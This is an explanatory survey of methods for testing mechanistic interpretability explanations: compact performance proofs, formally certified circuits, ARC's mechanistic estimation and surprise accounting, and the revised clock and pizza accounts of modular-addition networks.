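An explanation is hard to vary if we can't improve it with a small change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score:

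$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the data it was fitted to, and k(E) is its complexity in bits. The score is log₂ Acc(E) − k(E), and E is hard to vary if every small edit lowers it. For example, if adding an exception for one type of sentence improves the fit by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to describe, the score falls by 7. If the exception improved the fit by 10 bits and took only 3 to describe, the score would rise, so E would not be hard to vary.

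This penalises explanations that researchers have patched to fit each awkward result. It helps less with the XOR network, where all the surviving explanations fit the outputs perfectly. The first term is then the same for all of them, so the score depends only on complexity, which had already failed to single out one explanation.

Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation assigns to data nobody had when it was proposed, so explanations that successfully predict new results score higher. Researchers can use it to choose between explanations that have passed the same tests only if they have an experiment for which those explanations predict different results.

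Ayonrinde and Jaburi also compare four interpretability methods by how many of the virtues each takes into account. They consider compact proofs especially promising. These proofs use an explanation of a network to derive a guarantee about its performance. The explanation has to be both accurate and simple for the guarantee to be strong and take little compute to check.

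## Proving a performance bound from an explanation

A compact proof covers every input in a defined set, whereas the tests described so far check an explanation on a sample of inputs or interventions. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove that the transformers answer correctly on a minimum share of all possible inputs.

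### What a verifier does

The proof combines a mathematical argument that a program never overestimates a network's accuracy, whatever the network's weights, with a record of running that program on one particular network. Together they prove that the network's accuracy is at least the number the program returned. The argument is short and only has to be written once, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of computation in the run.

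Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, call this program a verifier. It takes the network's weights θ and an encoded explanation π, and returns a lower bound V on the true accuracy α:

$$V(\theta, \pi) \le \alpha(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

The bound has to hold even if the explanation is false. Otherwise a researcher could submit "this network is always right" as the explanation and get a perfect result. The only harm a bad explanation can do is make the bound too low to be useful.

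Two verifiers need no explanation. One returns 0 for every network, which is a valid lower bound because accuracy can't be negative. This takes no compute, but the bound is vacuous, meaning that it gives no information about the network's accuracy. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, which takes the most compute.

Without an explanation, a verifier can only compromise between these two. For example, it could run the network on a tenth of the inputs and count the rest as wrong. This would take a tenth of the compute but give an accuracy bound of at most 10%. If an explanation lets the verifier guarantee 95% accuracy with the same compute, the explanation must describe regularities that hold on the inputs the verifier skipped.

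### From an explanation to a bound

Wu and colleagues' verifier, which they wrote for networks that multiply permutations, works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation describes.
2. For each input, find a lower bound on the idealised network's margin, which is its score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one.
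3. For each input, find an upper bound on the distance between the two networks, which is the most by which the real network's margin could fall short of the idealised one's.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin exceeds the distance. The real network must be right on all of these.

Here is the calculation with invented numbers for three inputs:

| Input | Idealised margin, at least | Distance, at most | Real margin, at least | Proved correct? |
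|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| B | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 | No |
| C | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |

The verifier returns a bound of 2/3, or 67%. The real network may well be right on B, perhaps with a margin of 3.5, but the verifier has only proved a margin of at least −1.0, so B doesn't count. If the explanation described the network badly, the distances might all be 9.0, and the bound would fall to 0%.

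This saves no work with three inputs, but it does when a verifier can do steps 2 and 3 for many inputs at once. If the idealised network treats a class of inputs alike, one calculation gives the margin for all of them. The verifier can also bound the distance by comparing the two sets of weights, without running both networks on each input.

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, which replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that would harm the network most. This rules out replacement values that happen to improve the explanation's performance, as they did when the IOI circuit outperformed GPT-2 small on the TripleIO prompts.

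### Finding the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Each was trained on less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences, but their average accuracy across all possible sequences was 99.92%.

The researchers interpreted one network closely, then confirmed that the same explanation applied to the others. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1, so a 40 gets roughly 480 times as much attention as a 35. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without going through the head.

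They wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this account to different degrees. The simplest runs the network on every sequence. The "cubic" proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. This is enough because the head takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them alone. For instance, the verifier proves that the network is right on (9, 31, 50, 20) by checking sequences such as (9, 9, 50, 20) and (31, 31, 50, 20). The proof also assumes the worst possible order, which weakens the bound only slightly because order hardly affects these networks' output.

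The other 100 strategies, called "sub-cubic", avoid checking every combination of three numbers. If the smaller numbers are far enough below the largest, they get so little attention that the verifier can assume the worst case for what the head copies from them. If another number is too close to the largest, the verifier counts the sequence as wrong. Some of these strategies also replace the head's attention scores with an approximation that depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

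Gross and colleagues measure how much each proof relies on the explanation by counting the proof's unexplained dimensions. These are the values we would still need to look up to describe the network fully if we accepted the explanation's claims. Running the network on every sequence uses no explanation, so all 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences remain unexplained, or about 1.1 billion values. The table gives each proof's average bound across the 151 networks and the approximate number of arithmetic operations it requires.

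| Proof strategy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging step | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, approximate attention scores | 4 million | 4,000 | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation's error | 4 million | 4,000 | 28.4% |

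The cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than running every sequence, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The best sub-cubic proof in the table reduces compute by only another factor of about 16, but lowers the bound by another 25 points.

Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter. The researchers found that the parts they couldn't shorten seemed to be parts they didn't understand. For example, they had no account of how the weights produce the head's copying, so the verifier had to compute a 64-by-64 table of what the head copies.

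Across all the strategies, however, proofs that used more understanding gave looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since each simplification usually loses some information. We should therefore compare explanations using proofs that need similar amounts of computation. When the researchers did this, networks that fitted the explanation better got tighter bounds. They measured fit by how close the attention scores came to depending only on the size of the number. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds. The bound therefore depends partly on how accurate the explanation is and partly on other differences between the networks.

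The researchers reused the proofs on 604 more networks that take longer sequences as input. The cubic proof, which ran in under two minutes, guaranteed an average accuracy of 94.1% on sequences of five numbers, 91.4% on ten and 88.4% on twenty. Testing a network on every sequence of twenty numbers would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

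Testing a sample of sequences is enough to learn how accurate the network is. For the twenty-number networks, the researchers estimated 99.5% accuracy this way, much closer to the truth than the 88.4% the proof guarantees. The proof is more useful as a test of the explanation, because sampling gives the same estimate whether or not anyone understands the network. The proof also bounds accuracy separately for different groups of sequences, so researchers can calculate a guarantee for any other mix of those groups.

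### Small errors that add up

A trained network always deviates from an idealised one in many small ways with no apparent pattern, and the verifier has to allow for the worst way these deviations could combine. Suppose 100 deviations each raise or lower the margin by 0.1. If their directions are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But the verifier can't assume this without a proof, so it has to allow for a total of 10. With 10,000 such deviations, the typical total is about 10 and the worst case is 1,000. The gap therefore widens as the network grows.

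Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors, and they had trouble with them even in a one-layer network. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. A simple approximation of the product had only a small error. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately, to avoid the work of multiplying them out, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became vacuous. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

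Depth makes the problem worse because each layer can magnify the errors it receives. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) expresses this as a bound on the error after layer ℓ:

$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ is the new error the explanation introduces at that layer. Suppose K is 2 and δ is 0.1 at every layer, with no initial error. The bound grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over the first four layers, and reaches about 410 after twelve, the depth of GPT-2 small. The layers might shrink most errors in practice, but the verifier has to assume the largest magnification at every layer.

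The paper aims partly to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network and task. The researchers train a crosscoder, a second network that reconstructs the activations at many layers from one shared set of features, and show how, in principle, to turn it into a proof. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, they got non-vacuous bounds for individual MLP layers. They say a bound for the whole model would still be vacuous, and they have not yet worked out the complete proof for attention or the rescaling steps.

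Some of the error arises because the proof treats features separately, although several features can affect the same neuron at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of a neuron's total feature input on average. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 80% but increased reconstruction error by about 20%. The penalty reduces the new error at each MLP layer, but later layers can still magnify what remains.

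### What a bound leaves open

A tight bound proves that the network performs well, but not that the explanation is the only correct one. Two explanations that lead to the same idealised network get the same bound. If the verifier compares only the networks' outputs, it can also accept an idealised network that reaches the same answers through different steps. Comparing weights makes this less likely, because the idealised network then has to resemble the real one internally.

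Even so, a tight bound that takes little compute has a high likelihood ratio, because a wrong explanation would usually lead to an idealised network far from the real one. Wu and colleagues consider such a bound strong evidence for an explanation, but don't consider a vacuous bound strong evidence against one. Researchers have to translate the explanation from words into mathematics without a formal rule for doing so, and a clumsy translation may produce a vacuous bound even if the explanation is correct.

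The largest-number experiment shows how much the translation can matter. One change to the calculation, the averaging step in the table, doubled the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. Suppose the margin is the sum of two terms, which are 10 and 0 in one case and 0 and 10 in the other. The margin is always 10, but a verifier that adds the worst value of each term gets 0. If it first moves the second term's average for each case into the first term, it gets 10. The researchers knew from their explanation where this would help, but they doubled the bound without learning anything new about the networks.

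Wu and colleagues make the same allowance for an earlier explanation of permutation networks. They got only vacuous bounds from it, but they accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary.

The method also requires a precise definition of good performance. Gross and colleagues' approach works for any property that researchers can score formally, but "outputs the largest number" is much easier to score than most of what we want from a language model. They left the small rounding errors in computer arithmetic to later work, so a complete proof would need to bound those too.

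### Circuits with provable guarantees

Researchers can also prove things about a circuit without an explanation of how it works. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits using software that can prove a property for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. Their method offers two main guarantees.

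Input robustness means that the circuit C agrees with the full network G throughout such a region Z, when everything outside the circuit is fixed at constant values a:

$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \text{rest} = a) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

The tolerance δ is the largest difference in output that the researchers will accept.

Patching robustness keeps the test inputs fixed and varies the components outside the circuit. The circuit's output has to stay within the tolerance for every set of values those components could take on inputs in the region. This would rule out the circuit {A} in the earlier two-node example, where either node alone can make the output 1. When the input is 0, B could be patched with its value of 1 from the other input, which would change the output from 0 to 1. {A} had passed the test that fixed B at zero.

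Hadad and colleagues tested small image classifiers on four datasets. Their search removes components one at a time and keeps a removal only if the remaining circuit passes the check. When the search checked only sampled inputs, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits were input-robust, depending on the dataset. When it required a proof for each removal, all of them were. The proof requirement guarantees that 100%, so the lower figures are more informative. They show that a circuit can match the network on every sampled input and still disagree with it on nearly identical inputs.

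The certified circuits were only slightly larger than the others, but they took much longer to find. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average time rose from under a second to about 50 minutes. All of the circuits found with proofs passed the check for patching robustness, compared with between 33% and 63% of those found with zero or mean ablation.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. Their example has six nodes and two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. The output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1. Node 1 copies x₂, nodes 2 and 3 both copy x₁, nodes 4 and 5 are both 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, and node 6 is always 0. Nodes 2 and 3 cancel, as do nodes 4 and 5, so the output always equals x₂.

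| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks the circuit | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | {1, 2, 3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | {2, 4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | {1} |

The circuit {1, 2, 3} looks minimal if we remove one node at a time, but we could remove nodes 2 and 3 together, leaving {1}. The circuit {2, 4} has no redundant nodes, yet it is twice as large as {1} and shares no nodes with it. Proving that a circuit is subset-minimal therefore doesn't prove that it is the smallest circuit or the only one.

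A search that removes one component at a time is sure to end at a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't meet this condition. In the IOI study, for example, the larger circuit had a bigger faithfulness gap than the smaller one. Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees together meet the condition, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that any mixture of possible activations is also possible.

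These guarantees are narrower than a compact proof in some ways. They cover only regions around chosen inputs, and they establish that the circuit agrees with the full network, whether or not the network's output is correct. They also don't identify the algorithm the circuit runs. The software is improving but can't yet handle the largest models.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different problem, the way circuits change when researchers change the examples they search with. They run an ordinary search on many random subsets of the examples. A component is certified as in the circuit if nearly all the runs include it, and as out if nearly all leave it out. The method makes no decision about the rest. With a chosen level of statistical confidence, the certified decisions then stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples,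 where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Here τ is the share of runs that have to agree, and p is the probability of dropping each example from a run. When τ is 0.95, the guarantee covers five changes if p is 0.9 and none if p is 0.5. A useful guarantee therefore requires each run to leave out most of the examples.

On language tasks including IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with the same accuracy or better. This makes it less likely that a component is in the circuit only because of a few unusual prompts. But the guarantee covers the search's stability, not its correctness. If the search makes the same mistake on nearly every subset, the certified circuit will contain that mistake.

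## Measuring understanding without a worst-case proof

A compact proof has to allow for a network's small errors combining in the worst possible way, so its bound tends to get looser as the network grows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that hopes to check AI systems by analysing their weights, proposes using a best estimate instead of a bound. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates the idea with the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the best guess because nobody has found a pattern that would make zeros more or less common. ARC wants to treat the errors in a network the same way, assuming they are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

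ARC calls an argument like this a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, it can be wrong, but it can also give an estimate much closer to the true value. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) wrote one for the transformer that Gross and colleagues had studied, which outputs the largest of several numbers. The argument roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were.

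### Estimates that have to compete with sampling

ARC now calls the number such an argument produces a mechanistic estimate. A program deduces it from the network's weights and an explanation. The program may run the network on particular inputs, but it may not extrapolate the results to other inputs.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a hypothetical network that takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and an explanation that gives no reason to expect any output except 0. The network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimated average output of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest. If the network does always output 1, the mechanistic estimate is far too low and remains so until someone explains why the network behaves this way.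 The quality of a mechanistic estimate therefore depends on the explanation, unlike that of a sampled one.

ARC judges these estimates by comparing them with random sampling. If a network's true accuracy is p and we test it on N random inputs, the typical error of our estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If a network is right 95.3% of the time, estimating its accuracy from random inputs has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points with 100 inputs, 0.21 points with 10,000, and 0.021 points with a million. Each extra decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many inputs. A mechanistic estimate meets ARC's standard if its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling when both use about the same amount of compute.

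ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that makes this possible. The argument is that any discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a logic circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple analysis predicts 50%. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference arises because several gates share inputs, the explanation can include that fact and the program can use it to correct its estimate. If the circuit uses only the first 10 bits, and 49% is an accident of how it treats them, the explanation only needs to list those bits. The program can then run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. These cases make the conjecture plausible, but they don't show that researchers could find the explanation for a large trained network.

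So far ARC has met the standard mainly for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with random weights. Its method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the average, the correlations and, for more precision, the departures from a bell curve. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the compute, but with eight layers its most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

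Depth was also a problem in a contest that ARC launched in 2026 to improve on these methods. The first phase used random networks 32 layers deep. The entrant jamesrahenry, who reviewed the published write-ups, reports that purely analytic methods lost to those based on sampling. The second phase uses networks four times as wide and half as deep, and closes on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

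A random network has no learned algorithm to explain, so these results test the estimation method, not an explanation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the first step of a proof by induction. Training can make a few unusual features of the distribution very important, and the program would need an explanation to identify which ones to track.

### Counting surprise in bits

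ARC uses surprise accounting to judge when an explanation is complete, because competing with sampling doesn't show this. Surprise accounting measures how surprising the network's behaviour is before and after someone explains it. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling one fair coin flip carries 1 bit and correctly calling ten carries 10.

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise left given the explanation}$$

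The first term counts the coincidences in the network that the explanation relies on. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if we accepted the explanation and left everything else to chance.

ARC works through an example circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each process all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

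An analyst might first notice that the final gate is an OR. Recording this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so each of the 256 outputs now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

The next pattern is in the NOT gates. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT, the other half doesn't, but in later layers the two halves match. Checking this for 15 pairs of connections takes 15 bits. The pattern implies that the halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of "true" from 75% to about 78%.

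Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Checking the seven pairs of gates takes 7 more bits. Together, the patterns make the bottom half the negation of the top half. One half therefore always outputs "true", so the final OR does too, and no surprise is left.

| What the explanation includes | Bits to state it | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
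| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern in the NOT gates is real, but describing it takes 15 bits and saves just over 15, so on its own it barely shortens the description. Its value becomes clear only once the analyst has found the last pattern.

ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. In the example, ARC chose the top half at random and built the bottom half to negate it. That fixed 23 two-way choices, including the final gate, so there is no reason to expect an explanation with a total surprise below 23 bits.

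This also handles the extreme case of redrawing a network as a table of its outputs, which was a problem for causal scrubbing. A table of this circuit's outputs would take 256 bits, so the 23-bit explanation is preferred. If a network has memorised a set of facts and no shorter explanation exists, ARC accepts the table.

The counts depend on what else we think the network could have been. Noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit only because the example allows two kinds of gate. With four equally likely kinds, it would take 2 bits. For a trained network, researchers also have to estimate how much optimisation the training did.

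### Where the explanations run out

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies both standards to very small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the numbers one at a time, update a few hidden neurons after each, and then score every position. ARC measures their accuracy on random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.

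| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate competes with sampling? | Fully understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes, easily | Probably |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No | No |

The smallest network only has to find the lower of two numbers. Its possible inputs form a plane, which the network divides into six regions. Within each region, the difference between its two scores is a weighted difference of the two numbers. In four regions, checking which weight is larger proves that the network is always right. The other two contain pairs of nearly equal numbers, and the network is always right in them only if the weights are exactly equal. The weights match to within about 1 part in 2,000, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate this well by sampling would take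 tens of thousands of runs.

The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied, since training probably had to make those weights nearly equal.

Checking every region works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate roughly matched sampling, but ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network.

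The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC can explain five of them well. One approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if all were negative). Another stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. After the numbers 0.5 and 1.2, for example, the first neuron is at about 0.5 and the second at about 0.7. If 0.8 comes next, they change to 1.2 and 0. The other three compare the latest number with a running maximum, and two of them leave one recent number out of that maximum.

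ARC extended this idea into a hand-written network that is right 99% of the time. It needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the two can't be matched neuron for neuron. Five of the 16 have labels, but most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC hasn't matched most of the 16 to anything in the reconstruction. It also hasn't worked out how the errors in its approximations add up. Without that, it can't turn what it knows into a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy, even though five labeled neurons and a working reconstruction would look like good progress by the usual standards of circuit analysis.

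The failure is sobering for a task this simple, and ARC says it would consider a competitive estimate for this network a major breakthrough. In June 2026, a researcher at ARC wrote that they still had no non-trivial case in which they fully understood how to describe a network's structure and use it in an estimate. However, the failure doesn't show that the account of the five neurons is wrong. It also doesn't put the limit at exactly 32 parameters, since ARC doesn't report a comparable effort on networks between the two sizes.

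Passing the test would not necessarily mean that a person understood the network either. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided a program can use it. ARC requires much less readability than most circuit analysts do, but more accuracy.

### Luck, inputs and rare failures

An estimate can be accurate by luck. Someone who guessed that the 432-parameter network was right 95% of the time would be off by only 0.3 percentage points, and sampling would need about 5,000 runs to do that well. ARC therefore averages the error over many networks, so that a fixed guess would usually be wrong. It gets these networks by training new ones from different random seeds or, with less compute, by adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially. An explanation could also give an accurate estimate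 just by containing the answer, so ARC's formal version of the conjecture requires that one explanation can be used to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

Even with averaging, an estimate can sometimes improve without any added understanding. In ARC's contest, two teams found by trial and error that multiplying an analytic estimate by about 0.992 made it three times better. The constant works across many networks, so the improvement isn't luck, but jamesrahenry reports that nobody can explain it. Surprise accounting would at least penalize the constant, because someone had to tune it.

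The standard also depends on which inputs we average over. The 10-parameter network makes mistakes only when its two numbers are very close, so on a set of near-ties it would do much worse than 1 error in 13,000. Nobody can write down the distribution of inputs to a language model. The ARC researcher replies that we can learn about the inputs from samples, provided the analysis of the network itself stays mechanistic. Training may have shaped the network to look good on the examples we check, but nobody has shaped the world's data to fool us. For instance, if we knew that the inputs followed a bell curve with an unknown average, we could estimate the average from samples and deduce the rest. The researcher admits that ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

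Rare failures are a different problem. If a network fails on one input in a million, its accuracy falls by only 0.0001 percentage points. An estimate that only has to be as accurate as testing 10,000 sampled inputs could miss this failure completely and still pass.

ARC proposes estimating the probability of failure directly. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. ARC points out that estimating this by sampling outputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take only about 3 million. But the estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A valid proof could not contain this error, because it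 would have to establish independence before using it.

Some evidence suggests that the approach works on random networks. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. Sampling is worse than guessing zero for events that rare. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports that extrapolating from a language model's activations also beats ordinary sampling. It did less well than importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to trigger the event and then corrects for that bias. Importance sampling can't help when such inputs are too hard to find.

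## Modular addition: how a solved case was revised

Several research groups have explained small networks trained on modular addition, so we can check how well the first explanation has lasted. The task is to compute (a + b) mod p, the remainder when we divide a + b by p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 8 + 6 = 14 leaves 2. Five studies published since 2023 show how the explanation has changed.

### Turning addition into rotation

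In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons that adds two numbers modulo p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add the others, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

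In their explanation, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles:

1. The embedding, which is the vector the network assigns to each number, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wrap around the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two numbers using trigonometric identities:

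$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score that is highest when c is the right answer:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

For 8 + 6 with p = 12, frequency 1 puts each number 30° further round than the last, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The total is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score cos 30°, or 0.87. If the network also uses frequency 5, where each step is 150°, the answer 2 scores 1 again, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Across both frequencies, the right answer has a total of 2, and no other answer has more than 1.

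Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence. First, the network's weights and activations were periodic. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the embedding, and only five of those mattered in later layers. Second, ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost all of the weights from the MLP to the logits. Along these directions, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. Third, a formula containing products of sines and cosines at a single frequency closely fitted 433 of the 512 neurons. Fourth, removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

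They also used the explanation to study grokking. The loss measured using only the five frequencies began to fall well before the network could add unseen pairs. The network had therefore been building the general solution gradually, even though its accuracy on unseen pairs improved suddenly.

This evidence describes what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. The identities require multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), but an MLP neuron only takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' activations without deriving them from the weights, yet they described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered.

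### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock and argued that similar networks often use a different one. They trained one-layer transformers with p = 59, some with ordinary learned attention and others with constant attention. Constant attention gives every token the same weight whatever the input, so it can't help multiply the two numbers.

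Their second algorithm, the pizza, starts from the same circle but averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. For 8 + 6 on the clock face, the midpoint between 240° and 180° lies in the direction of 210°. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 30°. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on this line through the centre, so each answer has its own pair of opposite pizza slices. The MLP then doubles the angle, so 210° becomes 420°, which is the same as 60°, and 30° also becomes 60°.

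The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart on the circle, and this weakens the score:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but 0 for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, so a pizza with only this frequency can't distinguish the first pair's sum, 2, from the second's, 0. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores, and the network has to use other frequencies to resolve them.

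Zhong and colleagues proposed two metrics to tell the algorithms apart. One, gradient symmetricity, measures whether small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect a logit in the same way, by taking the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to each embedding. It should be close to 100% if the network averages the embeddings, but not if it multiplies them.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. A low value suggests the pizza algorithm, because it means that a − b largely determines the logit.

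| | Learned attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

They also removed all but one circle from the embeddings. In the constant-attention network, accuracy then fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza predicts. In the learned-attention network, accuracy did not depend on a − b, as the clock predicts. After this intervention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. These results are strong evidence that the constant-attention network doesn't use the clock.

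When Zhong and colleagues varied attention gradually from constant to learned, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched closer to the learned end. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also reports the pizza algorithm in its networks.

These two algorithms cover only networks that arrange the numbers in circles. Among transformers that got every validation pair right, only 34% of those with one layer met Zhong and colleagues' criterion for a circular embedding, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of them to later work.

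### The MLP as a sum of rectangles

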